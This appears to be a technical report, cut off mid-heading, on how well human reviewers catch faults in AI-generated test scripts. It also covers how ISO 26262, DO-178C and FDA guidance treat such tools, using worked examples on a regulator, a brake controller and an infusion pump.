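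Participants fixed 28 of the 71 silent faults (39%). When they missed one, they still rated their confidence at 4 or 5 out of 5 in 79% of cases.

One task was to add up a customer's charges, and the agent's code ignored refunds instead of subtracting them. Running the supplied example again would not necessarily show this, and neither would a test with a cancelled charge. A charge followed by an equal refund would, because the balance should be zero. The researchers traced how far each participant got:

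| Step reached | Cases out of 71 |
|---|---|
| Did something beyond the required check | 65 |
| Tested something relevant to the requirements | 40 |
| Produced a result that exposed the fault | 35 |
| Recognised the fault | 30 |
| Fixed it | 26 |

Participants fixed the other two faults without going through all these steps.

The main difficulty was thinking of a test that could fail, not laziness, since nearly everyone did some checking. Participants fixed the fault in 26 of the 35 cases (74%) where they had produced a result that revealed it, and in 2 of the 36 cases (6%) where they had not. Better programmers are probably better at both devising tests and repairing faults, so the test alone does not explain the whole difference. In five cases, people had the revealing result on the screen and did not recognise it, much as a reader might miss the 0.04 amperes in the lock computer's report.

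Participants spent an average of 10.8 minutes on tasks where they fixed the fault and 5.8 minutes on tasks where they did not. Some of the extra five minutes must have gone into the repair. Self-rated beginners fixed 17% of the faults, intermediate programmers 39% and advanced programmers 57%, although there were only six beginners and seven advanced programmers. Frequent use of AI agents made no detectable difference.

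The detection rate also ranged from 8% on one task to 75% on another. The rate depends heavily on the fault, so 39% is not a general measure of human reviewers' ability. The rate for a missing wait or a wrong sense mode could be anywhere in that range.

### Knowing that a model wrote the code

A company could require a label on generated code in the hope that reviewers will take more care. Khojah, Gomes de Oliveira Neto and colleagues (2026), in *Same Scrutiny, More Time*, tested whether labels have this effect, using an eye tracker with 32 software practitioners. People had written all the code, but the researchers labelled some passages as the work of a fictional AI tool. One of the four files converted temperatures between units, which is about as close to measurement code as any of these experiments came.

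Participants looked at labelled code for longer, up to 60% longer for one complicated 25-line passage. But their eyes moved across it in steps of the same length as before, which the researchers interpret as a sign that they read it no more thoroughly. The researchers did not measure how many faults participants found, so it is unclear whether the extra time was useful.

The labels included the supposed prompt, and seven of the 32 participants treated it as a requirement to check the code against. This is risky if the prompt is incomplete. The engineer's prompt for the regulator test did not mention lead resistance, so a script without remote sensing would match it. A reviewer also needs the original requirement and the details of the test set-up.

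In a larger experiment, reported in *Where AI Use Is Normalized, Author Seniority but Not AI Disclosure Biases*, Butler, Murphy-Hill and colleagues (2026) had 447 Microsoft engineers review four pieces of code, three of which contained seeded bugs. A note stating that the author had used AI changed neither the ratings nor the number of comments. However, engineers judged the same code to be worse and less secure when it was attributed to a junior colleague.

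Almost all of these engineers used AI to write code, so reviewers elsewhere may react differently. Most of the researchers work at Microsoft, which sells AI coding tools. Butler and colleagues report ratings and comment counts rather than the share of bugs found. They mention that some participants left no comments even on code with seeded bugs, and that the researchers then made at least one comment compulsory.

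#### Reading a model's review first

*Deep Learning-based Code Reviews* (Tufano, Martin-Lopez and colleagues, 2024) studied how starting from a model's review affects a reviewer. The researchers asked 29 developers to review programs seeded with bugs and with poor structure or documentation. Each developer was asked for three reviews: one without help, one with a review by GPT-4, and one with a complete list of the seeded problems, presented as machine-written. Some developers did not finish all three, so the study collected 72 reviews.

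The developers who had GPT-4's help kept 89% of the issues it flagged. They concentrated on the lines it had flagged and searched the rest of the code less. They reported a larger number of minor problems than unaided reviewers did, but not a larger number of serious ones.

GPT-4 is now an old model, and a current one would find more problems. The result for the complete list is less likely to be out of date. Developers saved no time even when given every seeded problem, because they still had to understand each comment and check it against the code. Review by a second model, as in the Cambridge project, may find more errors, but a team shouldn't count on it to shorten the human review.

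### Automation bias

Automation bias means accepting a machine's output with too little checking. Dissanayake and colleagues recount that Lisanne Bainbridge described the underlying problem in her 1983 essay "Ironies of automation". When a machine takes over routine work, people become its supervisors and lose the practice they need to step in when it fails. Later studies found that people monitor a reliable machine less closely and often defer to its recommendations instead of looking for other evidence. Trust, workload and the machine's reliability affect how much they defer.

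The code experiments fit this account but do not prove it. Participants in the study by Kaufman and colleagues accepted half of the wrong assertions, but they might have accepted just as many from a human author. It may just be harder to show that logic is wrong than to confirm that it is right. *Looks Fine to Me* has the same limitation, because every participant worked with an agent. In the eye-tracking experiment, the label made people spend more time on the code, which is the opposite of what we would expect from simple automation bias.

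Tufano and colleagues come closest to showing the bias, because their comparison included unaided reviewers. Developers given a model's review didn't accept it blindly, but it narrowed where they looked. In *Cognitive Biases in LLM-Assisted Software Development* (2026), researchers observed 14 developers and linked 12.6% of their actions involving a model to preferring suggestions based on who made them. The sample is small, and the classification depends on the observer's judgement.

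Dissanayake and colleagues also looked at whether a recent success affected how well participants caught silent faults. When a silent fault came right after a task the agent had visibly failed, participants fixed 12 of 24. When one task that the agent did correctly came in between, they fixed 1 of 11. A single success may have been enough to restore their trust. However, the second group had only six people, and across all task orders, people who had already seen a visible failure did no better than those who had not.

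If the effect is real, it matters for test scripts because most generated code works. A reviewer who has just approved thirty good scripts would be less likely to notice a fault in the next one.

### The hours that review takes

In a hypothetical example, an engineer needs 8 hours to write a test script and a colleague needs 2 hours to review it. A model then cuts the writing time to 1 hour.

| | Writing | Review | Total |
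|---|---|---|---|
| Without a model | 8 hours | 2 hours | 10 hours |
| With a model, review unchanged | 1 hour | 2 hours | 3 hours |
| With a model, unfamiliar code | 1 hour | 6 hours | 7 hours |

The saving is 70% if review takes as long as before, but only 30% if the reviewer has to work out what unfamiliar code does. Emerson's claim of up to 50% lies between the two. In the last row, review makes up six sevenths of the work, so a company that plans its staffing around writing code will have too few reviewers.

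There is some evidence that generated code takes more effort to review, though perhaps not three times as much. *Human-AI Synergy in Agentic Code Review* (2026) reports that human reviewers exchanged 11.8% more rounds of comments on AI-generated code than on human-written code. If review time rose by the same share, 2 hours would become about 2 hours and 14 minutes. But rounds of comments don't measure review time, and the study covered ordinary software, whose reviewers don't have to look up instrument behavior such as how a Keithley 2400 chooses its sense mode.

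Asking an assistant to explain the code may not make the review easier either. In *Feeling Easier, Working Harder* (2026), an AI assistant increased the workload of people trying to understand Java code, regardless of the code's size or their experience. They still had to understand the program, and also had to ask the assistant questions and compare its answers with their own understanding.

#### Spending the saved time on checks

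Engineers may use the time they save on writing code to test more thoroughly. *Like Taking the Path of Least Resistance* (2026) describes programmers who finished the earlier stages of a task faster with a model and had more time left for verification and debugging. Of the 16 who left the coding to the model, 11 spent the verification stage reading the code and checking that it followed the approach they had in mind.

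In the example above, a team that kept its original budget of 10 hours would have 9 hours for checking. It could spend 6 hours on a careful review and the other 3 on preparing the known-good and known-bad regulators, which it could reuse for the next script. The result would be much more trustworthy. The schedule may not allow this, however, since a manager who bought a tool to halve development time may not want to use the time saved for review.

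### More scripts and less attention

Teams may also use a model to write more tests. Suppose a team writes 100 scripts, 20 of them faulty, and its reviewer finds 70% of the faulty ones. With a model, the team produces 300 scripts with the same share of faults, and the hurried reviewer finds only 50% of the faulty ones.

before: 20 × 0.30 = 6 faulty scripts signed off

after: 60 × 0.50 = 30 faulty scripts signed off

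The team has three times as many scripts but five times as many undetected faults. If the reviewer had still found 70% of the faulty scripts, 18 would have got through. Half of the increase therefore comes from the larger number of scripts and half from less careful review.

The drop from 70% to 50% is an assumption based on reviewers having less time for each script. Reviewing 100 scripts at 2 hours each takes 200 hours. If reviewers have to cover 300 scripts in the same 200 hours, they have 40 minutes for each. In both main experiments, people who missed a fault had spent less time on it than people who found it. This doesn't prove that more time would have helped them, but it suggests that cutting review time to a third would be unwise.

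If deterministic checks remove half of the 60 faulty scripts before anyone reads them, a reviewer who catches 50% of the faulty scripts they read would sign off 15 instead of 30. The real improvement would probably be smaller, because these checks remove the faults that are easiest to find, such as an invented command, and leave the reviewer with the harder ones.

Public software projects show signs of less thorough review. *Comprehension Audits to Mitigate Risks from Automated AI Research* (2026) counted reviewers' comments per thousand lines of code in open-source AI research projects. By June 2026, the rate for changes made with AI was 36% of the rate in early 2024, when no changes showed signs of AI use. The rate for changes without any sign of AI had also fallen, to 46% of the early 2024 rate, so reviewers seem to be paying less attention to all code. Fewer comments could also mean that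 the code has improved.

### What engineers say they do

In *How Researchers Use and Verify AI Coding Assistants*, O'Brien, Milewicz and Eisty (2026) surveyed people whose work is closer to measurement. They analysed 527 written accounts from researchers who program, mostly at American universities. Each researcher described one recent task, such as handling data or plotting results, and how they had decided that the model's code was acceptable.

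In 53% of the accounts, the researcher ran the code. Only 3% mentioned automated tests and 2% a review by another person. People may have left out steps they took for granted, so the true figures could be higher. Running the code is still a weak check for a measurement, because code can finish running and still contain errors, as the regulator script did with four. The researchers' confidence in their checking was not reliably linked to the methods they reported. It depended more on how much they trusted the tool and themselves.

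Software testers describe a more deliberate process. Santana, Magalhaes and de Souza Santos (2025) interviewed 15 testers for *Software Testing with Large Language Models* between October 2024 and January 2025. Eight used models to write test cases, seven used them to write or improve automated tests, and nine said models saved time. The testers emphasised that a person has to check the output. Three used a model to examine test evidence, for example by comparing screenshots. If the same model writes a test and judges its evidence, a person may not see either the faulty code or the odd result.

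Many figures on the quality of generated code come from companies with a commercial interest in the subject. *3100 Opinions on Code Review in an AI World* (2026), a study of what practitioners write online, includes among its sources a CodeRabbit report that AI-written code has about 1.7 times as many issues as human-written code. CodeRabbit sells automated code review.

#### A pilot with automotive engineers

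Zinovyeva, Taleb and colleagues (2026), in *Generation and Verification*, tried out a coding assistant at AUMOVIO, a car electronics supplier. The assistant has separate tools to generate, edit and verify code. The verify tool checks code against rules based on automotive standards, and engineers can run it themselves on any code instead of relying on the agent to check its own work.

Nine developers used the assistant on their own projects for two weeks and then filled in a survey. Verify was selected four times, and generate and edit three times each, so the researchers' description of verify as the most-used tool depends on one answer. More interestingly, developers also ran verify on code people had written. The developers were volunteers, the researchers kept no usage logs, and most of the researchers work for Amazon Web Services, which hosted the models.

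The pilot also shows that automatic scores can mislead. On one set of rules, AUMOVIO's own C code had 2.45 violations per function and the best model's code had 1.22, but the generated code was not necessarily safer. Every generated function checked that its input data existed, whereas engineers often left this check out because another part of the program had already made sure of it. The tool only searched for patterns in the text, so it counted each omission as a violation.

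The developers were cautious despite the good scores. One said the output always followed the rules, five said it did most of the time, two said sometimes and one said never. Their caution seems justified because the researchers did not test whether the generated functions worked.

### What improves a review

Feedback on missed faults has the best evidence so far. Halfway through the experiment with the coding agent, Dissanayake and colleagues showed participants which of their first three solutions had failed. The share of silent faults that participants fixed then rose from 28% to 51%. More of their checks addressed the requirements, and they recognised more of the faults that these checks exposed, though they did not check more often. The experiment had no comparison group without feedback, so practice may account for part of the gain.

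A reviewer can also begin by looking for a case that the code would get wrong. In the think-aloud sessions, people who believed an assertion was wrong used such an example in 18 of 29 cases, mostly to confirm a suspicion they already had. In the coding agent results, people rarely fixed a fault they had not exposed, which suggests looking for such a case even without a suspicion. For the regulator script, the reviewer would ask what happens to a unit at 3.340 volts and follow that voltage through the leads to the final comparison.

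The order of work may matter too. O'Brien and colleagues cite experiments with other AI decision aids in which people relied less on wrong advice if they had to work on the problem before seeing the AI's answer, though this took more effort. A reviewer of test code could write down the expected settings, waiting time and limits before opening the script, and read any comments from a second model last.

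Giving reviewers less to read can save time. *AI-Assisted Fixes to Code Review Comments at Scale* (2025) reports a randomised trial at Meta in which reviewers took longer when they saw patches suggested by a model, because they felt obliged to check those too. When Meta showed the patches to the code's author and collapsed them for the reviewer, the delay disappeared. The trial measured review time, so it doesn't show that reviewers found more faults.

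Smaller changes and checklists are sensible precautions, but none of these experiments tested whether they help people find faults in generated code. The subjects for future research listed in *Who Pays the Review Cost?* (2026) still include reviewers' fatigue, their automation bias, and the kinds of evidence that would help them.

A team can measure how well its own reviewers catch errors by seeding generated scripts with faults. *To Tab or Not to Tab* (2026) describes a code-completion tool for students that occasionally makes an unsuitable suggestion on purpose, to test whether they are paying attention. A test team could do the same by deleting the remote-sensing command from one script in a review queue or changing a limit from 0.72 to 0.65 volts. Someone has to keep a list of the altered scripts and, if a reviewer approves one, remove it before it reaches the bench.

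The team needs a fair number of seeded scripts to estimate a reviewer's detection rate reliably. If a reviewer finds the faults in 7 out of 10 scripts, the true rate could be from about 35% to 93%. With 28 out of 40, the range narrows to roughly 53% to 83%. The first few scripts are still useful as feedback, because the reviewer learns the same day which fault they missed and what would have exposed it.

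## Tool qualification in road vehicles and aircraft

Checking every generated script takes hours, so teams want to know when they can rely on the model instead. ISO 26262 covers safety-related electronics in road vehicles, and DO-178C covers aircraft software. Both standards are older than today's language models, but their rules apply to any software tool and depend largely on who checks the tool's output.

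### Confidence levels in ISO 26262

Part 8, clause 11 of ISO 26262 has engineers classify each tool for a particular use. Bagnara (2021), in *The Qualification of Software Tools in Safety-Related Development*, sets out the two ratings they give it. Tool impact (TI) describes the harm an error in the tool could do:

- TI1: the tool can neither introduce an error into a safety-related product nor fail to detect one.
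- TI2: the tool can do at least one of these.

Tool error detection (TD) describes how confident the team is that its working process would prevent or catch the tool's errors:

- TD1: high confidence.
- TD2: medium confidence.
- TD3: all other cases, including those where nobody knows.

Together the ratings give the tool confidence level (TCL), as itemis' *Tool qualification* explains:

| | TD1 | TD2 | TD3 |
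|---|---|---|---|
| TI1 | TCL1 | TCL1 | TCL1 |
| TI2 | TCL1 | TCL2 | TCL3 |

A tool at TCL1 needs no qualification, while one at TCL3 needs the most rigorous kind. The names cause confusion because Siemens describes TCL1 as a high level of confidence and Bagnara describes it as a low one. Bagnara means the confidence the tool itself has to earn, which is low if other checks would catch its errors.

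For TCL2 and TCL3, the standard lists four qualification methods. How strongly it recommends each one depends on the product's automotive safety integrity level (ASIL), which runs from A to D, with D the most demanding. The last column shows the recommendations for TCL3 tools at the two highest levels:

| Method | What the team has to show | ASIL C and D |
|---|---|---|
| Increased confidence from use | The tool has already done the same job reliably | Recommended |
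| Evaluation of the development process | The supplier built the tool in a sound way | Recommended |
| Validation of the tool | Tests show that the tool meets its specification for this use | Highly recommended |
| Development to a safety standard | The supplier treated the tool itself as safety software | Highly recommended |

Teams validate a tool in their own environment, with the exact configuration they will use. The amount of testing varies widely. *Formal Verification of a Fail-Operational Automotive Driving System* (2021) describes validating an existing tool with a subset of all possible test cases, which it treats as sufficient. Bagnara expects tens of thousands of tests for a compiler.

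The user of a tool is responsible for qualifying it, even if the supplier provides ready-made tests and documents. Bagnara, whose company sells a code checker, calls talk of "certified tools" a marketing hoax. If a vendor advertised a language model as certified for ISO 26262, a carmaker would still have to assess it for use on its own test bench.

### One model in three workflows

Suppose a brake controller on a hardware-in-the-loop (HIL) bench must release the brake within 100 milliseconds after a wheel locks on ice. If an AI model writes the test script but sets the limit to 1,000 milliseconds, a controller that takes 400 milliseconds passes.

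The script never goes into the car, so the model can't introduce a fault into the controller through it. But an error in the script can leave a fault undetected on the bench, so the model is classed as TI2 however carefully the team works. The confidence level then depends on how likely the team is to catch the model's errors.

Now imagine 1,000 generated scripts, 50 of which contain an error that could hide a fault. In the most careful workflow, an engineer compares every line with the requirement and the bench set-up and finds 70% of the errors. The team also runs each script on controller software with seeded faults, such as a brake release after 150 milliseconds. A script with the 1,000-millisecond limit would pass this faulty controller and so reveal its own error. If these runs catch 90% of the errors the engineer missed, one or two remain:

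50 × 0.30 × 0.10 = 1.5

| Workflow | Impact | Detection | Level | Errors left |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Full review plus seeded-fault runs | TI2 | TD1, with evidence | TCL1 | 1.5 |
| Quick reading that finds half the errors | TI2 | TD2 at best | TCL2 at best | 25 |
| No review | TI2 | TD3 | TCL3 | 50 |

The detection rates are invented. The definitions of TD1 and TD2 contain no percentages, so the classification is a judgement. TD3 may be the more honest choice for quick reading, since programmers in experiments have missed half or more of the faults in generated code. Semiconductor Engineering's *Demystifying EDA support for ISO 26262 tool qualification* calls TD3 a "simple, safe choice". Without any review, a team could still argue for TD2 if later tests in a real car would expose a slow brake, but it would have to show that those tests cover the same requirements.

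#### What a claim of TCL1 has to prove

All three workflows use the same model, so a TCL1 rating depends on the engineer's review and the seeded-fault runs, not on the quality of the model. The evidence for the rating therefore has to come from that review and those runs. According to Bagnara, the team documents its evaluation and an independent party reviews it.

A team could support the claim with seeded scripts, which can test the whole process as well as a single reviewer. Catching 20 out of 20 sounds impressive, but a process that catches only 86% of errors has about a 5% chance of doing that. With 60 out of 60, the corresponding rate is 95%:

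0.86^20 ≈ 0.05

0.95^60 ≈ 0.05

The claim also becomes invalid when the process changes. If a manager halves the review time to meet a deadline, the tool's classification may change to TCL2 or TCL3 even if the model is unchanged.

Seeded-fault runs may work less well on the errors the reviewer missed than the calculation for the careful workflow assumed. If the engineer wrongly thinks the 100 milliseconds start when the driver releases the pedal, that misunderstanding could affect both the review and the choice of seeded faults. Using a model as the reviewer creates a similar risk, because models make many of the same errors. For this reason, Zinovyeva and colleagues kept the checker in their AUMOVIO assistant independent of the generator, and they write that extending the assistant to test generation would require the same separation.

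*An AI-Based Toolchain Vision for Developing Safety Critical and Compliant Systems* (Slotosch, 2025) proposes a development process in which AI tools write and review software and tests. Conventional checks such as static analysis and code coverage validate the results, leaving only a few steps to people. Slotosch describes the concept as primarily theoretical. It looks too optimistic for test scripts, because a script with a limit of 1,000 milliseconds passes static analysis and can run every line of the controller's code even if the requirement sets a different limit. The checks would also have to compare the script with the requirement before they could support TD1.

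According to Semiconductor Engineering's *For SoC ISO 26262 compliance should all EDA tools be TCL1*, tools at TCL2 and TCL3 are acceptable once the team has qualified them, and it is a common misconception that every tool must reach TCL1. Qualification is realistic for a compiler but much harder for a language model, so carefully reviewing the scripts is more practical.

### Verified output in DO-178C

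Aircraft makers follow DO-178C, known in Europe as ED-12C, and its companion for tools, DO-330. In *AC 20-115D* (2017), the US Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) tells applicants to satisfy all the objectives for their software's level. The levels run from A, the most critical, to E, for software whose failure has no effect on safety. Level E has no objectives, so the rules for tools matter only at levels A to D. EASA's *AMC 20-115D Airborne Software Development Assurance Using EUROCAE ED-12 and RTCA DO-178*, the European counterpart, follows the FAA document as far as practicable.

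A tool needs qualification when it eliminates, reduces or automates a process in DO-178C and nobody verifies its output, according to *Tool Qualification Impacts* (2020) from the Forum for Aeronautical Software, a user group of the two bodies that publish these standards. Even a compiler usually doesn't need qualification, because tests of the finished software verify its output.

If a tool does need qualification, DO-178C assigns it a tool qualification level (TQL) according to three criteria. The table combines the levels given by Rapita Systems and Pothon (2013), in *DO-330/ED-215 Benefits of the New Tool Qualification Document*:

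| Criterion | Level A | Level B | Level C | Level D |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1. The output becomes part of the aircraft's software and could contain an error | TQL-1 | TQL-2 | TQL-3 | TQL-4 |
| 2. The tool could miss an error, and the team also uses it to justify cutting other checks | TQL-4 | TQL-4 | TQL-5 | TQL-5 |
| 3. The tool could miss an error, but the team makes no such wider claim | TQL-5 | TQL-5 | TQL-5 | TQL-5 |

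To be qualified, a TQL-1 tool has to meet 76 objectives, while a TQL-5 tool has to meet only 14 and needs no evidence of how the supplier developed it.

#### The model, the script and the bench software

Aircraft brakes also have anti-skid control, so the brake test example applies to them too. An engineer writes a test case in which a wheel locks during landing and the brake must release within 100 milliseconds. The model turns the test case into a test procedure, here the script.

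Pothon's example of criterion 3 is a tool that produces test procedures from test cases. Its qualification counts towards a single objective, "Test procedures are correct". A model that writes test scripts therefore needs qualification at TQL-5 if nobody checks the scripts. If the team also uses the model's work to justify dropping another check, criterion 2 applies, and the model needs TQL-4 for software at level A or B.

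That objective applies to the script whether a person or a model wrote it. Somebody has to show that the script's limit is 100 milliseconds and that its clock starts when the wheel locks. If they do this thoroughly for every script, the model needs no qualification. DO-178C has no counterpart to medium confidence, so a quick reading leaves the output unverified and doesn't lower the qualification level.

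At the more critical software levels, some objectives also require independence, meaning that someone other than the author does the checking. An engineer who wrote the prompt and asked for five revisions is close to being the script's author, so a cautious team would have a colleague check it.

The bench software that runs the script and records the verdict is a separate tool with its own risks. *Industrial-Strength Model-Based Testing* (2013) argues that tools that automate safety tests need qualification because an undetected tool failure could mask an error in the product. A correct script can still produce a false pass if the bench software reads an old value from memory.

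### Why a language model is hard to qualify

The tool's requirements are the first difficulty in qualifying a language model at TQL-5, although the level looks achievable because it has only 14 objectives and the supplier would not have to reveal how it trained the model. Pothon explains that users write down what they need the tool to do, check that these requirements are complete, and test the tool against them in the environment where they will use it.

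The requirements for a converter that turns each row of a table into a line of script might fit on one page. A chatbot's requirement would be something like "write a correct script for any test case an engineer describes", which no set of tests could cover. If the team restricted the chatbot's input to a table of signals, values, waiting times and limits, an ordinary program with fixed templates, like the one in Volvo's system, could do the same job and would be far easier to qualify.

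Language models also vary in what they produce. The Forum for Aeronautical Software lists how a tool's determinism is ensured among the information that may affect its qualification. ELISA, a project on the use of Linux in safety-critical systems, raised the same problem at a workshop in June. Its *Introduction AI based tooling* (2026) describes AI results as approximations that do not really fit the predictability of a qualification process, and concludes, "Until the qualification standard is updated, we need a human in the loop".

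A company can reduce the variation by running a fixed model with fixed settings, so that the same prompt gives the same script. But the next test case needs a different prompt, and even a small change in the prompt can spoil a draft, as in the Stellantis trial, so repeatable answers to old prompts are weak evidence about the answer to a new one.

Updates cause a third difficulty. Bagnara warns that changing a single compiler option can lead a checker to analyse the wrong code. A model's configuration includes its version, its standing instructions, its settings and any examples or documents the software adds to the prompt. If the vendor replaces the model in September, the tests run in August were tests of a different tool. The same problem limits "increased confidence from use", because a team would need a long record with one version, and a better version may be available by the time the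 team has that record. A model on the company's own server changes only when the company changes it.

### Freezing the script instead

These objections all concern relying on the model, so an engineer can avoid them by relying on the script instead. Once the team has frozen the script, it is an ordinary text file that people can read and run on faulty controllers, and a new version of the model doesn't change it. Bagnara quotes the railway standard EN 50128, which lets a team show that a tool's output is sound "by the same process steps as if the output was done in manual operation".

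This reply seems convincing for scripts that people actually check, though checking them takes up some of the time the model saved. It doesn't cover an agent that rewrites its script during a test, because then there is no fixed file to approve.

Freezing requires version control, software such as Git that stores every version of a file and shows which lines changed. Suppose an engineer approves version 1.3 of the brake script, and a colleague later asks the model to rename one signal. The model returns the whole script with the new name, but it has also changed the limit from 100 to 1,000 milliseconds. The comparison shows two changed lines out of 300, so a reviewer can easily notice the new limit.

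This works only if the model leaves the rest of the file alone. If it also reformats the file, all 300 lines may show as changed and hide the one that matters. The team can run an automatic formatter on both versions before comparing them, or reject the edit and ask for a smaller one.

The files a script depends on need the same control as the script itself. If the script reads its limit from a spreadsheet, anyone who edits the spreadsheet can change the test without editing the script. The approved version should include the spreadsheet, the signal list and the libraries the script calls. The test bench can compare a digital fingerprint of these files with the approved one and block official results if the two differ.

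Zinovyeva and colleagues also recommend logging the prompts, the context, the model's identity and the reports from the checking tools. If an engineer finds that one model version confused milliseconds with seconds, they can use the log to identify which other scripts to examine, although the log doesn't prove that a script is correct.

#### Qualifying the checker

A team with thousands of scripts could write a small program to compare every signal name and limit with the requirements table, then qualify that program instead of the model. DO-330 includes guidance on using a qualified tool to verify the output of an unqualified one. The program's requirements would be short and its results repeatable, so meeting 14 objectives would be a reasonable amount of work.

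A model could help write the checker. In another paper, the Forum for Aeronautical Software explains that unqualified tools used to build a new tool are a concern for TQL-1 to TQL-4, which leaves out TQL-5. The team would still have to test the finished checker thoroughly. The checker would catch an incorrect limit of 1,000 milliseconds, but not a clock that starts at the wrong moment, unless the table also specified the starting event. An engineer would have to keep checking whatever the table leaves out.

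### What regulators and standards bodies have said since 2025

The European Union Aviation Safety Agency (EASA) has applied the existing principle to AI tools. In a September paper for Asia-Pacific aviation authorities, EASA (2026) wrote that tools whose outputs are "fully and independently verified" may not need qualification, but that an organisation relying on unverified output in safety-related work should qualify the tool to a level that matches the risk. EASA also warns that placing a human "in the loop" is not enough, and asks for a workable role with training and clear responsibility.

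Most of EASA's other recent work on AI concerns systems that help fly aircraft or manage traffic. In November 2025, the agency proposed detailed specifications for trustworthy AI in NPA 2025-07. They cover systems that learn from data, and a later extension is to cover generative AI, among other subjects, according to Unmanned Airspace's *EASA opens consultation on AI in aviation*. In June, EASA (2026) published a draft of its next AI concept paper, which adds reinforcement learning, symbolic AI and advanced automation, and took comments until 12 August. A slide by Waller in *EASA Artificial Intelligence (AI) Roadmap* shows that the agency treats AI tools as a separate strand of work for 2024 to 2027.

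The FAA's position on generated test code is less clear. Unmanned Airspace reported that the agency planned a policy statement for late 2024 that would ask applicants to disclose any use of AI in their systems or in preparing documents. The FAA's March 2025 notice, *Use of Generative AI Tools and Services*, applies only to the agency's own employees and contractors, so an aircraft maker can't use it to justify a generated script.

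SAE International, an engineering standards body, and its European counterpart EUROCAE are preparing a joint aviation standard on AI, ED-324/ARP6983. As of June, they planned to publish it at the end of 2026, according to ELISA's *Facilitated feedback and discussion and comparison of markets views* (2026). SAE has also issued an information report, *Use of Models and Tools for Aircraft Systems Development* (2026), with two worked examples of how engineers can establish confidence in a tool. One example covers a network analysis tool, which has a far narrower job than a chatbot.

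For road vehicles, the most relevant document may be the draft of ISO 22440, on functional safety and AI systems. According to ELISA's slides, it has an appendix on classifying and qualifying AI tools, which existing standards lack. ISO is also revising ISO 26262. Comments on the second working draft of part 8, which contains the tool rules, closed on 3 March 2026, according to ISO. Part 6, on software development, had moved further, to a draft for ISO members to review. A working draft can still change considerably, so a team classifying a model today has to use clause 11 of the 2018 edition of part 8.

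## Sign-off rules for medical devices, laboratories and licensed engineers

A team that relies on the script instead of the model still needs someone to approve the script. Medical device makers, accredited laboratories and licensed engineers each have rules on who may sign, what evidence must support the signature and who is responsible for mistakes.

### A flow test for an infusion pump

An infusion pump pushes a drug into a patient's vein at a set rate. In this constructed example, a pump set to 100 millilitres per hour must deliver between 95 and 105. At the end of the production line, each pump runs water into a beaker on a balance for six minutes, so a perfect pump delivers 10 millilitres. A model writes the script, which ends with these lines:

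```python
delivered = mass_end - mass_start    # grams, taken as millilitres
expected = 100 * 6 / 60              # 10 ml in six minutes
print("PASS" if abs(delivered - expected) <= 5 else "FAIL")
```

The tolerance of 5 millilitres is right for a full hour, but for six minutes it should be 0.5 millilitres. The script therefore accepts any rate from 50 to 150 millilitres per hour, so it passes a pump that delivers a painkiller 40% too fast.

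### The FDA's four steps

The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) requires device makers to validate software they use in production or quality management. *Computer Software Assurance for Production and Quality Management System Software* (2026) gives the FDA's guidance on how to do so. On 3 February 2026 it replaced guidance finalised in September 2025. A new regulation that incorporates ISO 13485, the international quality standard for medical devices, had taken effect the day before. The FDA considers the old and new requirements substantially similar. Manufacturers may depart from the guidance, but they must still validate the software. The guidance doesn't cover validation of the software inside a medical device, such as a pump.

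#### Intended use

The manufacturer first writes down what the software is for. Software that automates testing counts as a direct part of production, so the manufacturer has to validate the flow script.

A model that writes a test script and is not used afterwards seems to need only a light check, which leaves nearly all the effort for the script. The FDA gives the similar example of a debugger that a programmer uses to write a quality system and removes before the system goes live. The manufacturer needs to check the debugger only lightly because it plays no part in production. An agent that judged each pump itself, however, would be production software.

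#### Risk

Next, the manufacturer considers which failures are reasonably foreseeable, even if unlikely. The process risk is high if a failure could cause a quality problem that foreseeably compromises safety. The FDA's examples include software that determines, with "limited or no additional human awareness or review", whether a product is acceptable. The flow script does this, and a pump that runs too fast can seriously harm a patient.

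In another example, the FDA accepts a lower rating for software that orders materials, because a qualified person checks them before use. A manufacturer might make the same argument here because an inspector sees every result, but the inspector can't check a result shown only as the word PASS. An inspector who also saw the reading of 14.0 grams, and knew that it should be about 10, could stop the pump.

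#### Assurance activities

The manufacturer then chooses checks to match the risk. For high-risk software, the FDA suggests considering scripted testing, which means test cases with steps and expected results written down in advance. A simulated balance can supply the cases for the flow script:

| Water collected | Flow rate | Correct verdict | Generated script |
|---|---|---|---|
| 9.4 g | about 94 ml/h | fail | pass |
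| 9.6 g | about 96 ml/h | pass | pass |
| 10.4 g | about 104 ml/h | pass | pass |
| 10.6 g | about 106 ml/h | fail | pass |

Two wrong verdicts out of four expose the tolerance.

The FDA also recognises unscripted methods such as error guessing, in which testers look for failures they know from experience. Someone who has run flow tests might think of a loose tube, which testing with a simulated balance would not reveal. If a pump delivers 10.8 millilitres but 0.6 millilitres drips beside the beaker, the balance shows about 10.2 grams, and the pump passes even with the correct tolerance, although it is too fast.

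As with the regulator, the team also needs a real unit that should fail, confirmed with a separate calibrated meter. An easy way to get one is to set a pump to 106 millilitres per hour and run the test for a setting of 100. Without the meter, nobody would notice if the pump ran 2% slow, in which case it would deliver only 103.9 millilitres per hour and should pass.

#### The record

The last step is a record of the evidence. For the flow script, it could look like this:

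| Item | Entry |
|---|---|
| Intended use | Decides whether a finished pump meets its flow requirement, with no further review |
| Risk | High: a wrong pass could send out a pump that overdoses patients |
| Tests | Four simulated masses, one leaking tube, two real pumps set to 94 and 106 ml/h |
| Issues | Version 1.0 used the hourly tolerance; version 1.1 corrects it and passes all repeated cases. A leak can hide a fast pump, so the operator now checks the tube before each run |
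| Conclusion | Version 1.1 is acceptable for this use |
| Names | Tester and date; approver's signature and date |

A manufacturer can also record an issue and justify not fixing it. The script treats a gram of water as a millilitre, although a millilitre weighs about 0.998 grams at room temperature. A pump that delivers 105.2 millilitres per hour would therefore narrowly pass, despite being 0.2 over the limit. The manufacturer could explain why that excess doesn't matter, but correcting the script to divide the mass in grams by 0.998 would be easier.

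The FDA recommends collecting only as much evidence as the risk justifies, and prefers system logs to screenshots. In several of its worked examples, high-risk functions need an authorised person's signature, while the others need only the date and the name of the tester or assessor. The recommended record does not include who wrote the code.

The amount of validation evidence that already exists for test software depends on who wrote it. A manufacturer that buys the software can start from the supplier's validation, which may be enough for some low-risk functions. A script newly generated by an AI model has no equivalent evidence, because the model's supplier has never tested that script.

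### What an accredited laboratory must show

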